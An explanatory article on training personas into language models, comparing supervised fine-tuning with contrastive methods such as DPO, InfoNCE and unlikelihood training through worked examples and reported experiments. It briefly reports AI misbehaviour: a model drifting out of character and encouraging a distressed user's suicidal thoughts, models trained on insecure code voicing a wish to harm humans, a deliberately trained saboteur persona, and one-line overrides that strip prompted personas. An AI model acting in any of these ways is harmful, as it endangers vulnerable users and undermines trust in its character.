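# Supervised fine-tuning and contrastive learning for training a persona into a language model

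## What does it mean to train a persona into a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots, game characters and AI assistants all run on such models, and each speaks with some persona, a stable identity with its own traits, values and manner of speaking. A developer can ask for a persona in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The developer can also train the persona in, which changes the model itself. The two main families of training method are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and contrastive learning. SFT gives the model example replies to imitate. Contrastive learning gives it both wanted and unwanted replies, and makes the wanted ones more likely relative to the unwanted ones. Its most common form is now direct preference optimization (DPO), which works on pairs of replies.

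### From tokens to replies

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

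p(reply | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about its favourite animal. If "I" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "love" has 0.2 after that and "horses" has 0.03 after "I love", then "I love horses" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.003. "I love dogs", with 0.3 for its last word, comes out ten times as likely. (Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product for a long reply is vanishingly small.)

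The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of books, news articles, code and forum posts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, the network needs some representation of how he talks and what he wants. A pre-trained model can therefore already produce many characters.

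Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, deliberately chosen body of text. To give the chatbot a love of horses, a developer might train it on replies that express that love until the 0.03 probability rises to 0.6, which makes the whole reply twenty times as likely. Training raises the probability by adjusting weights that the model uses for everything, so the change also affects answers to questions that weren't in the training data. Many persona experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W, trains two much smaller matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product, so that the new matrix is W + γBA. *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in its experiments on small and medium-sized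 datasets.

### A profile, a character, an assistant

Researchers use the word "persona" for at least three different training targets, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

The oldest kind of persona in this literature is a short profile of facts. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the PersonaChat dataset, which much of the early work relies on. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each, like "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Workers then chatted in pairs to get to know each other, each taking on a random profile, which produced 10,907 dialogues and 162,064 utterances. One worker, whose profile mentioned four children and a favourite television series, answered a greeting with "My children and I were just about to watch Game of Thrones."

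A model could do well on such data just by matching words between profile and reply, so a second group of workers rewrote the profiles. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The rewritten profiles showed how much the models had relied on shared words. One model picked the true next utterance out of 20 candidates 32% of the time without a profile, 51% with the original profile and only 35% with the rewritten one. People who chatted with the best model could tell its profile from a random one 81% of the time, against 59% for a version without a profile. Adding the profile barely raised their ratings of the model's consistency, from 3.36 to 3.44 out of 5, while humans doing the same task scored 4.36.

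The persona of a fictional or historical character can include what the character doesn't know, as well as facts about them. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained nine separate copies of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to play figures such as Beethoven, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. When an interviewer asked the Beethoven model how to write a sorting program in Python, it replied, "I'm sorry, I don't understand what you mean", and asked for an explanation. A copy trained without scenes showing this kind of ignorance answered the programming question.

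An AI assistant's default character is the persona that most people meet, and it doesn't have to be described in the prompt. Developers produce it in post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Character training is the part of post-training that shapes personality, values and manner. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*, a recipe that combines DPO with SFT, and used it to give small open models eleven different personalities. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B replied "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version also declined, but it suggested that "you must be planning on becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger or something" and pointed to legal supplements.

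In PersonaChat, a model learns to use any profile it is given, so changing the profile changes the persona. The Beethoven model has one character trained into its weights, though its training examples still begin with a short description of the scene. An assistant has to stay in character without a profile or a scene description.

### Why a description in the prompt is often not enough

Prompting takes little effort, is easy to reverse, and can work well with a capable model. In Shao and colleagues' interviews, ChatGPT prompted with a one-paragraph description of the persona did about as well as their much smaller trained models. But a prompted persona can fail when the description is missing, a long conversation crowds it out, or a user overrides it.

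Software can drop the persona description without anyone noticing. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent named Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that began to speak of Paul as someone else. The software had sent the description only at the start of a session, so on later turns the model saw only the conversation so far. In a reconstruction of this setup with automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, while none of 20 failed when the software sent the description on every turn. The conversation history was sometimes enough to maintain the persona, and none of 20 sessions broke after a conversation with many references to Paul. But a normal-looking chat was weak evidence that the persona was intact. Ten agents showed no open break because the user had not addressed them by name, yet all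 ten identified themselves as Claude when asked who was speaking.

A persona description can also lose influence while it is still in the model's context. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, all of which fit in the model's context window, the maximum text it can read at once. The models still became less faithful to their characters, and this happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. On personality questionnaires, the models moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers they gave with no persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an earlier finding of significant drift within eight rounds, along with a proposed explanation that the opening instruction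 has less influence relative to the rest of the context as the conversation grows.

A single sentence can override a persona that exists only in the prompt. When Maiya and colleagues appended instructions such as a request to drop all role-play and answer from one's "real identity", prompted personas often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Fine-tuned personas withstood these instructions best on average across the three models, none of which was larger than 8 billion parameters.

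In all of these failures the model falls back on the character that post-training gave it, and training a persona changes that character. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, describes character training as "changing the weights and crafting a stable, base persona". The persona is only relatively stable, though. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open models' internal activity strayed from its usual pattern in assistant mode. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to that pattern, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own workings drew them away. They concluded that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found drift from the assistant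 persona that was large in some models and almost absent in others.

### Why character matters for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and in people's interests. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) is the best-known public argument that persona training is part of this research. The company first used character training on its Claude 3 models, aiming to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It argued that character is more than a product feature, though it can look like one, because a model's dispositions determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations, including ones that no rule about harmful requests covers. It described training good and lasting traits as "in many ways a core goal of alignment".

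For example, Anthropic had to decide how Claude should handle contested opinions. It considered having Claude adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, but rejected this as pandering. It also rejected having Claude hold middle-of-the-road views, because that is still a single political outlook, and having it profess no views, which would be misleading because models pick up leanings in training whatever they profess. It settled on traits, written in the first person, that favour candour about those leanings and interest in other people's views.

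To train the traits into Claude, Anthropic had it write the kinds of messages a user might send that were relevant to a given trait. Claude was then shown the traits, wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores replies, and used that model to train Claude. Claude generated all the data, but human researchers checked how each trait changed its behaviour.

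Lambert is less sure that safety is the point, and thinks companies will mostly use such methods to please users. The same techniques can instil any trait, good or bad; one of the eleven personas that Maiya and colleagues trained was a deliberate saboteur. Serious failures of persona can also be unintended. Lu and colleagues ran a test conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, in which the model drifted out of its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

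Marks and colleagues argue that every training example matters because training on a reply makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain why models trained only to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm humans.

### Only what to say, or also what not to say?

SFT trains a model only on replies that someone wants. Anthropic's rankings also include low-ranked replies, which are examples of what to avoid.

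For the chatbot that loves horses, SFT raises the probability of "I love horses", and because probabilities sum to one, other replies must become less likely. The SFT loss (the quantity that training reduces) doesn't specify which ones, so it doesn't specifically target "I am afraid of horses", which contradicts the persona while sharing most of its vocabulary. A contrastive loss can use that sentence as a negative example, meaning text that training pushes the model away from. The developer then has to choose the negative examples, and a badly chosen one may teach the model to avoid the wrong thing, such as the word "afraid" in every context.

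A model can still learn the limits of a character's knowledge by imitating examples. Shao and colleagues wrote fewer than 100 scenes per character in which someone presses the character about matters outside its era and the character is baffled. Supervised fine-tuning and contrastive learning differ in whether the loss includes the unwanted reply itself.

The PersonaChat experiments gave an early hint that the choice of loss matters. Zhang and colleagues trained some models to generate replies word by word and others to rank a true reply above wrong ones. Given 20 candidates, the best ranking model picked the true reply 51% of the time and the best generative model 12.5%. As they acknowledged, this test favours the ranking models, which were trained to rank. Human partners also rated the ranking model as more consistent (3.44 against 3.14), but it chose among sentences that people had written,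 which gave it an advantage unrelated to the loss.

### Teachers, students and KL divergence

Methods also differ in who writes the training text. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a teacher, which for personas is often a model with the character description in its prompt. Training is off-policy when the teacher, a human or another outside source writes the text, and on-policy when the student writes it during training and something else scores it.

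Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but come in positions a novice will rarely reach. Similarly, a student model trained only on flawless portrayals of Beethoven has never practised continuing a conversation after its own mistake, so one mistake can lead to another. Researchers call this exposure bias. In on-policy distillation, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, the student writes the text and the teacher's probability for each token serves as the reward. Both SFT and contrastive learning can be on-policy or off-policy, since a developer can run SFT on the model's own best replies or run DPO on pairs that other models wrote.

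To measure how far a student's probabilities lie from a teacher's, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and the result is zero only when P and Q are identical. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), weights each output by how often the teacher produces it, while reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), weights it by how often the student produces it.

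Suppose a witty teacher answers a question with wordplay 49% of the time, with deadpan irony 49% of the time and with a bland, out-of-character remark 2% of the time. Two imperfect students try to copy it (the divergences use natural logarithms):

| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordplay | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Irony | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Bland remark | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
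| Forward KL | 0 | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The broad student scores better on forward KL, which heavily penalises the narrow student because it has almost stopped using irony, and the teacher uses irony half the time. The narrow student scores better on reverse KL, because the broad one keeps producing bland remarks that the teacher hardly ever makes. Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning that it pushes a student towards one of the teacher's behaviours instead of a spread over several.

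SFT on a teacher's replies minimizes the forward KL. Its average loss is the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy (a measure of how varied the teacher's replies are), which training cannot change. This pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, even if it also produces some replies that the teacher would not give. A student able to copy the teacher perfectly would reach zero KL in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only to the extent that the copy is imperfect.

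## How does supervised fine-tuning teach a persona?

Supervised fine-tuning takes a conversation that stops where the persona is about to speak, adds the reply that the developer wants, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more likely. The loss for one reply adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens:

loss = − Σ log p(token t | context, tokens before t)

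For "I love horses", with the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.03, the three terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 3.51, so the loss is 5.81. Most of it comes from "horses", the word that expresses the persona. If training raises that word's probability to 0.6, its term falls to 0.51.

The "tokens before t" always come from the training example, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. It lets a program compute the loss for every token of a reply at once, but it also means the model never continues its own text during training.

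A persona shouldn't learn to talk like its users, so training programs mask the user's messages in each conversation. The model still receives them as context, but the loss excludes their tokens. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models this way on scenes from novels. Each example contains an instruction describing the scene and the characters, followed by the dialogue, but only one character's lines count towards the loss. Choosing a different character from the same scene gives another example.

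### What the loss aims at

Let q(y) be the share of training replies that are reply y, and p(y) the model's probability for it. As with a teacher's replies, the average loss is the forward KL plus an entropy:

− Σ q(y) log p(y) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) − Σ q(y) log q(y) = KL(q ‖ p) + entropy of q

Only the KL term depends on the model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the same derivation and describes the result as widely known. The loss is lowest when the model produces each reply as often as it appears in the data. If one in twenty training replies contradicts the profile, a model that fits the data perfectly will contradict its profile one time in twenty. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that SFT fits the frequencies of the demonstrations without explicitly distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones.

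### One training step on three replies

Suppose a user invites the horse-loving chatbot to go riding, and the chatbot has only three possible replies. It says "Yes, I love horses" with probability 0.2, the generic "That sounds like a nice day out" with probability 0.5, and "No, I'm afraid of horses", which contradicts the persona, with probability 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each whole reply as a single choice with its own score, or logit. Softmax turns the three logits into probabilities.

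The training data contains the first reply, so the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise if each logit rose. It equals the probability minus one for the first reply and the probability itself for the others, which gives (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Training moves each logit against its gradient, so with a step size of 0.1 the logits change by +0.08, −0.05 and −0.03.

| | In persona | Generic | Contradicts persona |
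|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Gradient on the logit | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability after one step | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| Probability after many steps | 0.900 | 0.054 | 0.046 |

The harmless generic reply gets a harder push than the contradiction, only because it was more likely to begin with. SFT does make the contradiction much rarer, from 0.3 to about 0.046 by the time the wanted reply reaches 0.9. But the contradiction's share of the remaining unwanted replies rises from 37.5% to about 46%. (DPO can instead single out the contradiction as the rejected reply.)

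In a real model, the same thing happens at every token, across a vocabulary of many thousands. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as raising the probability of the target token and lowering the probability of all the others. The paper compares SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a score, on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. SFT changed probabilities throughout the response, while reinforcement learning changed them for only a small subset of tokens. The three-reply example also leaves out that real replies share words and weights, so a step that makes "horses" more likely may make "I'm afraid of horses" more likely as well.

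### Where the replies come from

SFT copies the frequencies in its data, so its results depend heavily on who wrote the replies. PersonaChat's crowdworkers wrote natural conversations to fit a profile, but paying people to do this limits the size of a dataset. In *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with existing conversations instead. They trained a small model to extract facts about the speaker, such as a liking for apples, from a message, and ran it over 5.6 billion Reddit comments. This produced a dataset of 470 million utterances with 36 million extracted facts.

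Novels offer richer characters. The CoSER dataset covers 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the scenes, taking the spoken lines from the original text but sometimes inferring the accompanying thoughts and actions. But people in novels don't talk much like chatbot users. *CharacterCraft* (2025) describes a dataset of dialogue from Chinese novels whose developers revised the lines the character responds to, making them closer to everyday language.

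The cheapest approach is to have a stronger model write the dialogues. Shao and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to write the scenes for their Beethoven and other characters, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCharacter*, trained customizable role-playing models on a large collection of synthetic personas. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that synthetic dialogue is less faithful to established characters. They point to Higgs-Llama-3 70B, which was fine-tuned on synthetic dialogues and scored 54.7 out of 100 on their test, against 55.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. This evidence is weak because the gap is smaller than the variation between Higgs's runs and the two models differ in more than their role-playing data.

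For a persona that has to hold without a description, developers use prompt distillation. They put the persona description in a model's prompt, collect its replies to many user messages, delete the description and train on what remains. The teacher can be the same network as the student, since the description is the only difference between them. In symbols, training reduces

KL( p_teacher(reply | description, message) ‖ p_student(reply | message) )

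*KDRL* (2025) gives the proof for any teacher. The student has to express the persona without the text that produced it in the teacher, so training has to store the persona in the student's weights. The student also learns the teacher's lapses unless someone filters them out.

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, bledden's small replication of the character-training recipe by Maiya and colleagues, omitted the character description from half of the training dialogues. After training, 84% of the models' replies stayed in character without a prompt, but so did 64% of the untrained model's replies, which suggests that the judge was lenient. The recipe also included DPO, so the improvement may not be due to SFT alone.

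### Few words carry the persona

A common complaint about SFT is that most of the words it trains on have nothing to do with the persona. Li, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning to Know Myself* (2023), call this persona sparsity. In their example, a speaker whose profile mentions singing gives a 19-word reply about being an art student, and only the four words "I like to sing" concern that part of the profile. Changing "sing" to "swim" would make the reply contradict the profile, while a reply like "Wow, I think it is fantastic" would ignore it. They argue that models ignore the profile because so few training replies touch on it that it can look like noise, and that models get words like "sing" wrong because the loss weights every word equally.

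Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still affect the model unequally. The gradient on a target token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability. For a filler word that the model already predicts with probability 0.99, that is 0.01, while for "sing" at 0.05 it is 0.95. Predictable filler therefore has little effect on training, but words that are hard to predict have a large effect even when they are irrelevant to the profile. A reply that never touches on the profile doesn't train the model to use it.

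Experiments give conflicting results on how much this matters. In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on PersonaChat. A classifier compared each reply with every sentence of the profile, adding a point if the reply expressed that sentence and subtracting one if it contradicted it. The average score fell from 0.333 to 0.173 after fine-tuning. Human annotators also rated the tuned model's replies less consistent with its persona, though more coherent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.641 after the first stage of their method. Training on the human replies alone in the second stage lowered the score to 0.442, while using DPO in that stage raised it to 0.909.

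These numbers partly reflect what the score rewards. In one test conversation, the other speaker said that Florida has lots of doctors. The DPO-trained Llama replied that it loved Florida and had a dog named Pedro, which earned a point because the dog was in its profile. People don't mention their profile in every message, so a model that imitates them well will lose points whenever it leaves its profile out.

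Hong and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they fine-tuned DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, on PersonaChat, the share of replies that expressed something in the profile rose from 8% to 31%. Li, Liu and colleagues saw DialoGPT's score fall from 0.485 to 0.125 after similar training. The two groups used different sizes of DialoGPT and different classifiers, which may explain some of the disagreement. (Sparsity also makes evaluation harder, according to *CharacterBench* (2025), because many replies reveal nothing about the character.) On this evidence, SFT can teach a model to ignore its profile but doesn't generally do so.

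One remedy is to make the data denser. Li, Hu and colleagues turned each sentence of a profile into the answer to a question, such as "I like playing basketball" in reply to "What sports do you like?", and added these pairs to the ordinary SFT data. Hong and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale with a Reddit dataset, using the usual likelihood loss and no negative examples. Their model expressed its profile in 42.7% of replies, compared with 11.6% for a version trained without profiles.

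They also had to correct a bias they had introduced by extracting the profiles from the replies. Every profile in the data was relevant to what came next, so a model could learn to bring up its profile whatever the conversation was about. They added unrelated facts to the profiles so that the model had to find the relevant one. Without this step, the figure was 33.8%, and human ratings of persona consistency were also lower.

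CoSER shows how much the content of the data can matter for larger models. Its test has a model act out 200 scenes from novels, half of them from books kept out of training. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, judges the result and subtracts points for each flaw. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B from 53.0 to 56.5 and Llama 3.1 70B from 55.5 to 59.1, close to GPT-4o's own score of 60.0. Three human annotators rated the larger CoSER model 6.8 out of 10 and GPT-4o 5.0.

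When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed the characters' inner thoughts from the training data, the 70B model scored only 56.0, losing most of its gain. The training loss was the same in both cases. A likely reason for the drop is that a character's thoughts reveal more about the character than the spoken lines do. Cersei Lannister, for example, may think angrily while speaking politely.

### No penalty for contradictions

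SFT also never shows the model examples of contradictions to avoid. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT as a form of reinforcement learning in which someone else writes the text and every token gets a score of one, so no token gets a negative score.

Hong and colleagues' results allow a direct test, because they counted contradictions separately. One test profile included "I like to drink wine." The model trained without profiles told a partner who was discussing wine that it didn't drink, while the model trained with them agreed enthusiastically. Across the whole test set, however, the share of replies that contradicted the profile barely moved:

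| Training | Expresses profile | Contradicts profile |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit without profiles | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| Reddit with profiles | 42.7% | 5.8% |
| Reddit without profiles, then PersonaChat | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Reddit with profiles, then PersonaChat | 39.1% | 4.1% |

With better data, SFT taught the model to talk about itself more and to choose the right fact more often. Among replies that either expressed or contradicted the profile, the share of contradictions fell from 31% to 12% in the first pair of rows and from 21% to 9% in the second. The overall contradiction rate doesn't show this improvement because a model that talks about itself more has more chances to get something wrong. The differences of about a point in the last column are too small to interpret, because the classifier that produced them gets roughly one in fifteen of its test items wrong.

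### Training only on good conversations

Teacher forcing causes exposure bias, which means the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. If a model trained to play Beethoven mistakenly gives advice about Python, its context on the next turn contains a Beethoven who knows Python, and the most natural continuation is more advice. Masking doesn't help, because it only changes which tokens count towards the loss, and the model still reads the same text.

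Most of the careful recent evidence comes from mathematics. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) compares SFT on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's own solutions with SFT on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. When using the model's own solutions, it chose a correct one if the model had produced any. The model trained on its own solutions solved 70.6% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 69.4% for the one trained on the teacher's, and kept more of its ability to follow instructions (41.7% compared with 38.8%). But with 64 attempts at each problem, the model trained on the teacher's solutions solved more problems in a harder competition test.

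Text from a teacher causes a second problem, so this isn't a clean test of exposure bias. The teacher's solutions often required a token to which the student gave a low probability, at a point where it gave another token a high one. Many of these conflicts involved spaces, line breaks and mathematical notation, which have little to do with whether a solution is right. But such habits can matter a great deal for a persona. If a character speaks in clipped sentences, the student has to learn to put full stops where it otherwise wouldn't. So a finding that teacher-written text does harm in mathematics may not apply to teaching a manner of speaking.

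CoSER's test is closer to how exposure bias would affect a persona. The model plays every character for up to 20 turns, so after the opening it is building on its own text. Models fine-tuned on text from other sources still beat the models they started from, which suggests that exposure bias was not severe. The 8B model's score for fidelity to the characters rose from 40.2 to 46.9, while its score for storyline quality, which covers narrative flow and logical consistency, hardly changed (72.3 to 73.0). Models scored higher when the scene began with three messages from the novel instead of none, which fits the idea that good earlier text helps a model stay in character.

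*ACTOR* (2026), a paper on literary role-play, includes a case in which an untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model does badly on the same test. In a scene about designing a dome, a character addresses himself by name, and then two characters repeat almost the same description of a handshake instead of discussing the design. CoSER 8B avoids the repetition and raises a question about the dome's shape, although its conversation soon turns to general reassurance. The two models have different base models and this is one selected scene, so it can't show that SFT made the difference. Twenty turns is also short compared with the dialogues of more than 100 rounds in which Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw prompted characters fade.

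## What did contrastive learning first add to dialogue models?

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups added contrastive losses to the training of small dialogue models, hoping to eliminate repetition, stock phrases and self-contradiction. Contrastive learning was already an established way to train networks to recognise images and speech.

### The InfoNCE loss

The best-known contrastive loss is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It trains an encoder, a network that turns an input into a representation, which is a list of numbers that a program can compare with other such lists. The encoder receives a context and several candidates. One candidate, the positive, really belongs with the context, and the negatives come from elsewhere in the data. The loss is lowest when the positive is the easiest to pick out. *When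 Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the usual modern form:

loss = − log [ exp(s₀/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) ]

Here s₀ is the similarity between the context and the positive, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose someone invites the horse-loving chatbot to go riding. The invitation has similarity 0.8 with "Yes, I love horses", 0.6 with "No, I'm afraid of horses" and 0.1 with "My printer is broken". At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives the replies probabilities of 0.880, 0.119 and 0.001, and the loss is 0.13. Training pulls the invitation and the wanted reply together and pushes the other replies away, each in proportion to its probability. It therefore pushes the contradictory reply about 150 times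 as hard as the one about the printer. At a temperature of 1, it would push only 1.6 times as hard.

The choice of negatives affects what the encoder learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained encoders on recorded speech and tested how well the representations identified individual speech sounds. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from other recordings of the same speaker, and 57.3% when they came from a mixture of speakers. The mixture probably lowered accuracy because the encoder could often find the positive by voice alone. Similarly, a dialogue model that only has to reject remarks on unrelated topics, such as printers, can succeed by matching topics without learning anything about the persona.

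InfoNCE also has a different optimum from SFT. The ideal score for a reply is proportional to p(reply | context) / p(reply), which is how much more common the reply is in this context than in general. Suppose "I don't know" follows 2% of all messages and 2% of invitations to go horse riding, while "I love horses" follows 0.01% of all messages and 1% of those invitations. SFT on this data would make "I don't know" twice as likely as "I love horses" after an invitation. But the ratio is 1 for "I don't know" and 100 for "I love horses", so contrast with random replies favours the more specific answer.

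An encoder doesn't generate text, though. To apply contrastive learning to a model that does, researchers had to decide whether to compare the model's internal representations, its candidate next tokens, or whole replies.

### Contrast between internal representations

In 2022, a small language model that always chose its most likely next token often got stuck repeating itself. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, blamed the representations that GPT-2 computes for the tokens it has read. Within a sentence, these had cosine similarities above 0.95. Their method, SimCTG, adds a penalty to the SFT loss for every pair of distinct tokens in a text, and averages it over the pairs:

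penalty = max(0, ρ − 1 + similarity of the two tokens)

With the margin ρ at 0.5, two tokens with similarity 0.95 incur a penalty of 0.45, and tokens with similarity below 0.5 incur none. The loss only pushes the tokens of a text apart, because the positive example for each token is the token itself.

"A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation" tested SimCTG, its contrastive training method, on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. It scored the variety of the generated text from 0 to 1, with repeated phrases lowering the score. When the model always chose the most likely token, SimCTG hardly helped, scoring 0.05 against 0.04 for ordinary likelihood training. With contrastive search, a way of choosing tokens that penalises candidates for resembling earlier ones, the SimCTG model scored 0.95, the same as human text, while the ordinary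 model scored 0.24.

The ordinary model already scored 0.94 when it sampled at random from the most likely tokens, so SimCTG's advantage over sampling was in coherence. Human raters gave SimCTG with contrastive search 3.25 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.92 for the ordinary model with sampling. When both models used contrastive search, SimCTG raised coherence from 3.27 to 3.73 on everyday English conversations, but only from 3.28 to 3.32 on Chinese ones, because the Chinese model's representations were already well spread out.

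In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) measured how crowded the representations were in 38 models, which covered 16 languages and had up to 30 billion parameters. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 had the crowding that SimCTG was meant to fix, and contrastive search worked well on other models without extra training. SimCTG also wouldn't have done much to keep a persona consistent, since a reply like "I'm afraid of horses" can contradict the profile without repeating a word of the conversation.

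*Enhancing Personalized Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Latent Variables* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied contrastive learning to the representation of the persona itself. Its GPT-2 model turns a whole profile into one vector, then derives several more from it (four in the main version), each meant to hold a different kind of fact. An InfoNCE-style loss pulls vector 1 of one profile towards vector 1 of another and away from the other profile's vectors 2, 3 and 4. Over many profiles, each position should come to hold one kind of fact, such as work or hobbies, without anyone labelling the facts. Another part of the network then weighs the vectors by how useful they are for the reply.

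They tested this on ConvAI2, a dataset derived from PersonaChat, and removed the contrastive loss to see what it contributed:

| | With contrast | Without contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency score | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| BLEU-1 (word overlap with the human reply) | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Distinct-1 across the test set | 5.6 | 7.1 |

Distinct-1 is the number of different words as a percentage of all the words in a set of replies. Contrastive learning made the replies more consistent but less varied across the test set, a trade-off that Tang and colleagues acknowledge. However, the full model gave more varied answers than ordinary GPT-2 when each model generated five replies to the same message.

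The model received profiles only during training, so at test time it had to guess a suitable persona from the conversation. This limited how consistent it could be. For example, when a character whose hidden profile listed him as a lawyer was asked whether he was a policeman, the model answered, "Yes, I am a special policeman".

### Making particular words less likely

Unlikelihood training acts directly on the probabilities of tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation With Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it on the argument that the likelihood loss is itself to blame for dull and repetitive text. Their solution adds a term for unwanted tokens:

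loss = − Σ log p(wanted token) − α Σ β log(1 − p(unwanted token))

The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and β can give some unwanted tokens more weight than others. The second term is close to zero when an unwanted token already has a low probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches one.

The three replies from the SFT example show the difference this makes. As before, each reply counts as a single choice, and α and β are both 1:

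| | In persona | Generic | Contradicts persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gradient from SFT | −0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Gradient from unlikelihood | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.30 |
| Total | −0.89 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so it now lowers the contradiction's score about twice as much as the generic reply's, whereas before it lowered it less. But unlikelihood alone would train the persona poorly. It raises the other replies' scores in proportion to the probability they already have, so the generic reply would gain more than the one in persona.

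In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) penalised several kinds of unwanted token in a Transformer with eight encoder and eight decoder layers that they had pre-trained on Reddit. To reduce repetition, they had the model write replies during training and penalised tokens in phrases it had already used or had copied from the context. On ConvAI2, copied phrases fell by 69% and repeats within a reply by 89%.

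Unlikelihood training reduced the overuse of common words by penalizing each word according to how much more the model used it than people did. The most frequent words, which make up 40% of human text, made up 49% of the ordinary model's text and 43% after moderate unlikelihood training. Stronger training matched the human figure but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 11.4 to 14.4. A model choosing evenly among twelve words has a perplexity of 12.

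The experiment on contradictions matters most for personas. It used Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from PersonaChat, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it, or contradicts it. Training applied the likelihood loss to the agreeing and neutral pairs and the unlikelihood loss to the contradictions.

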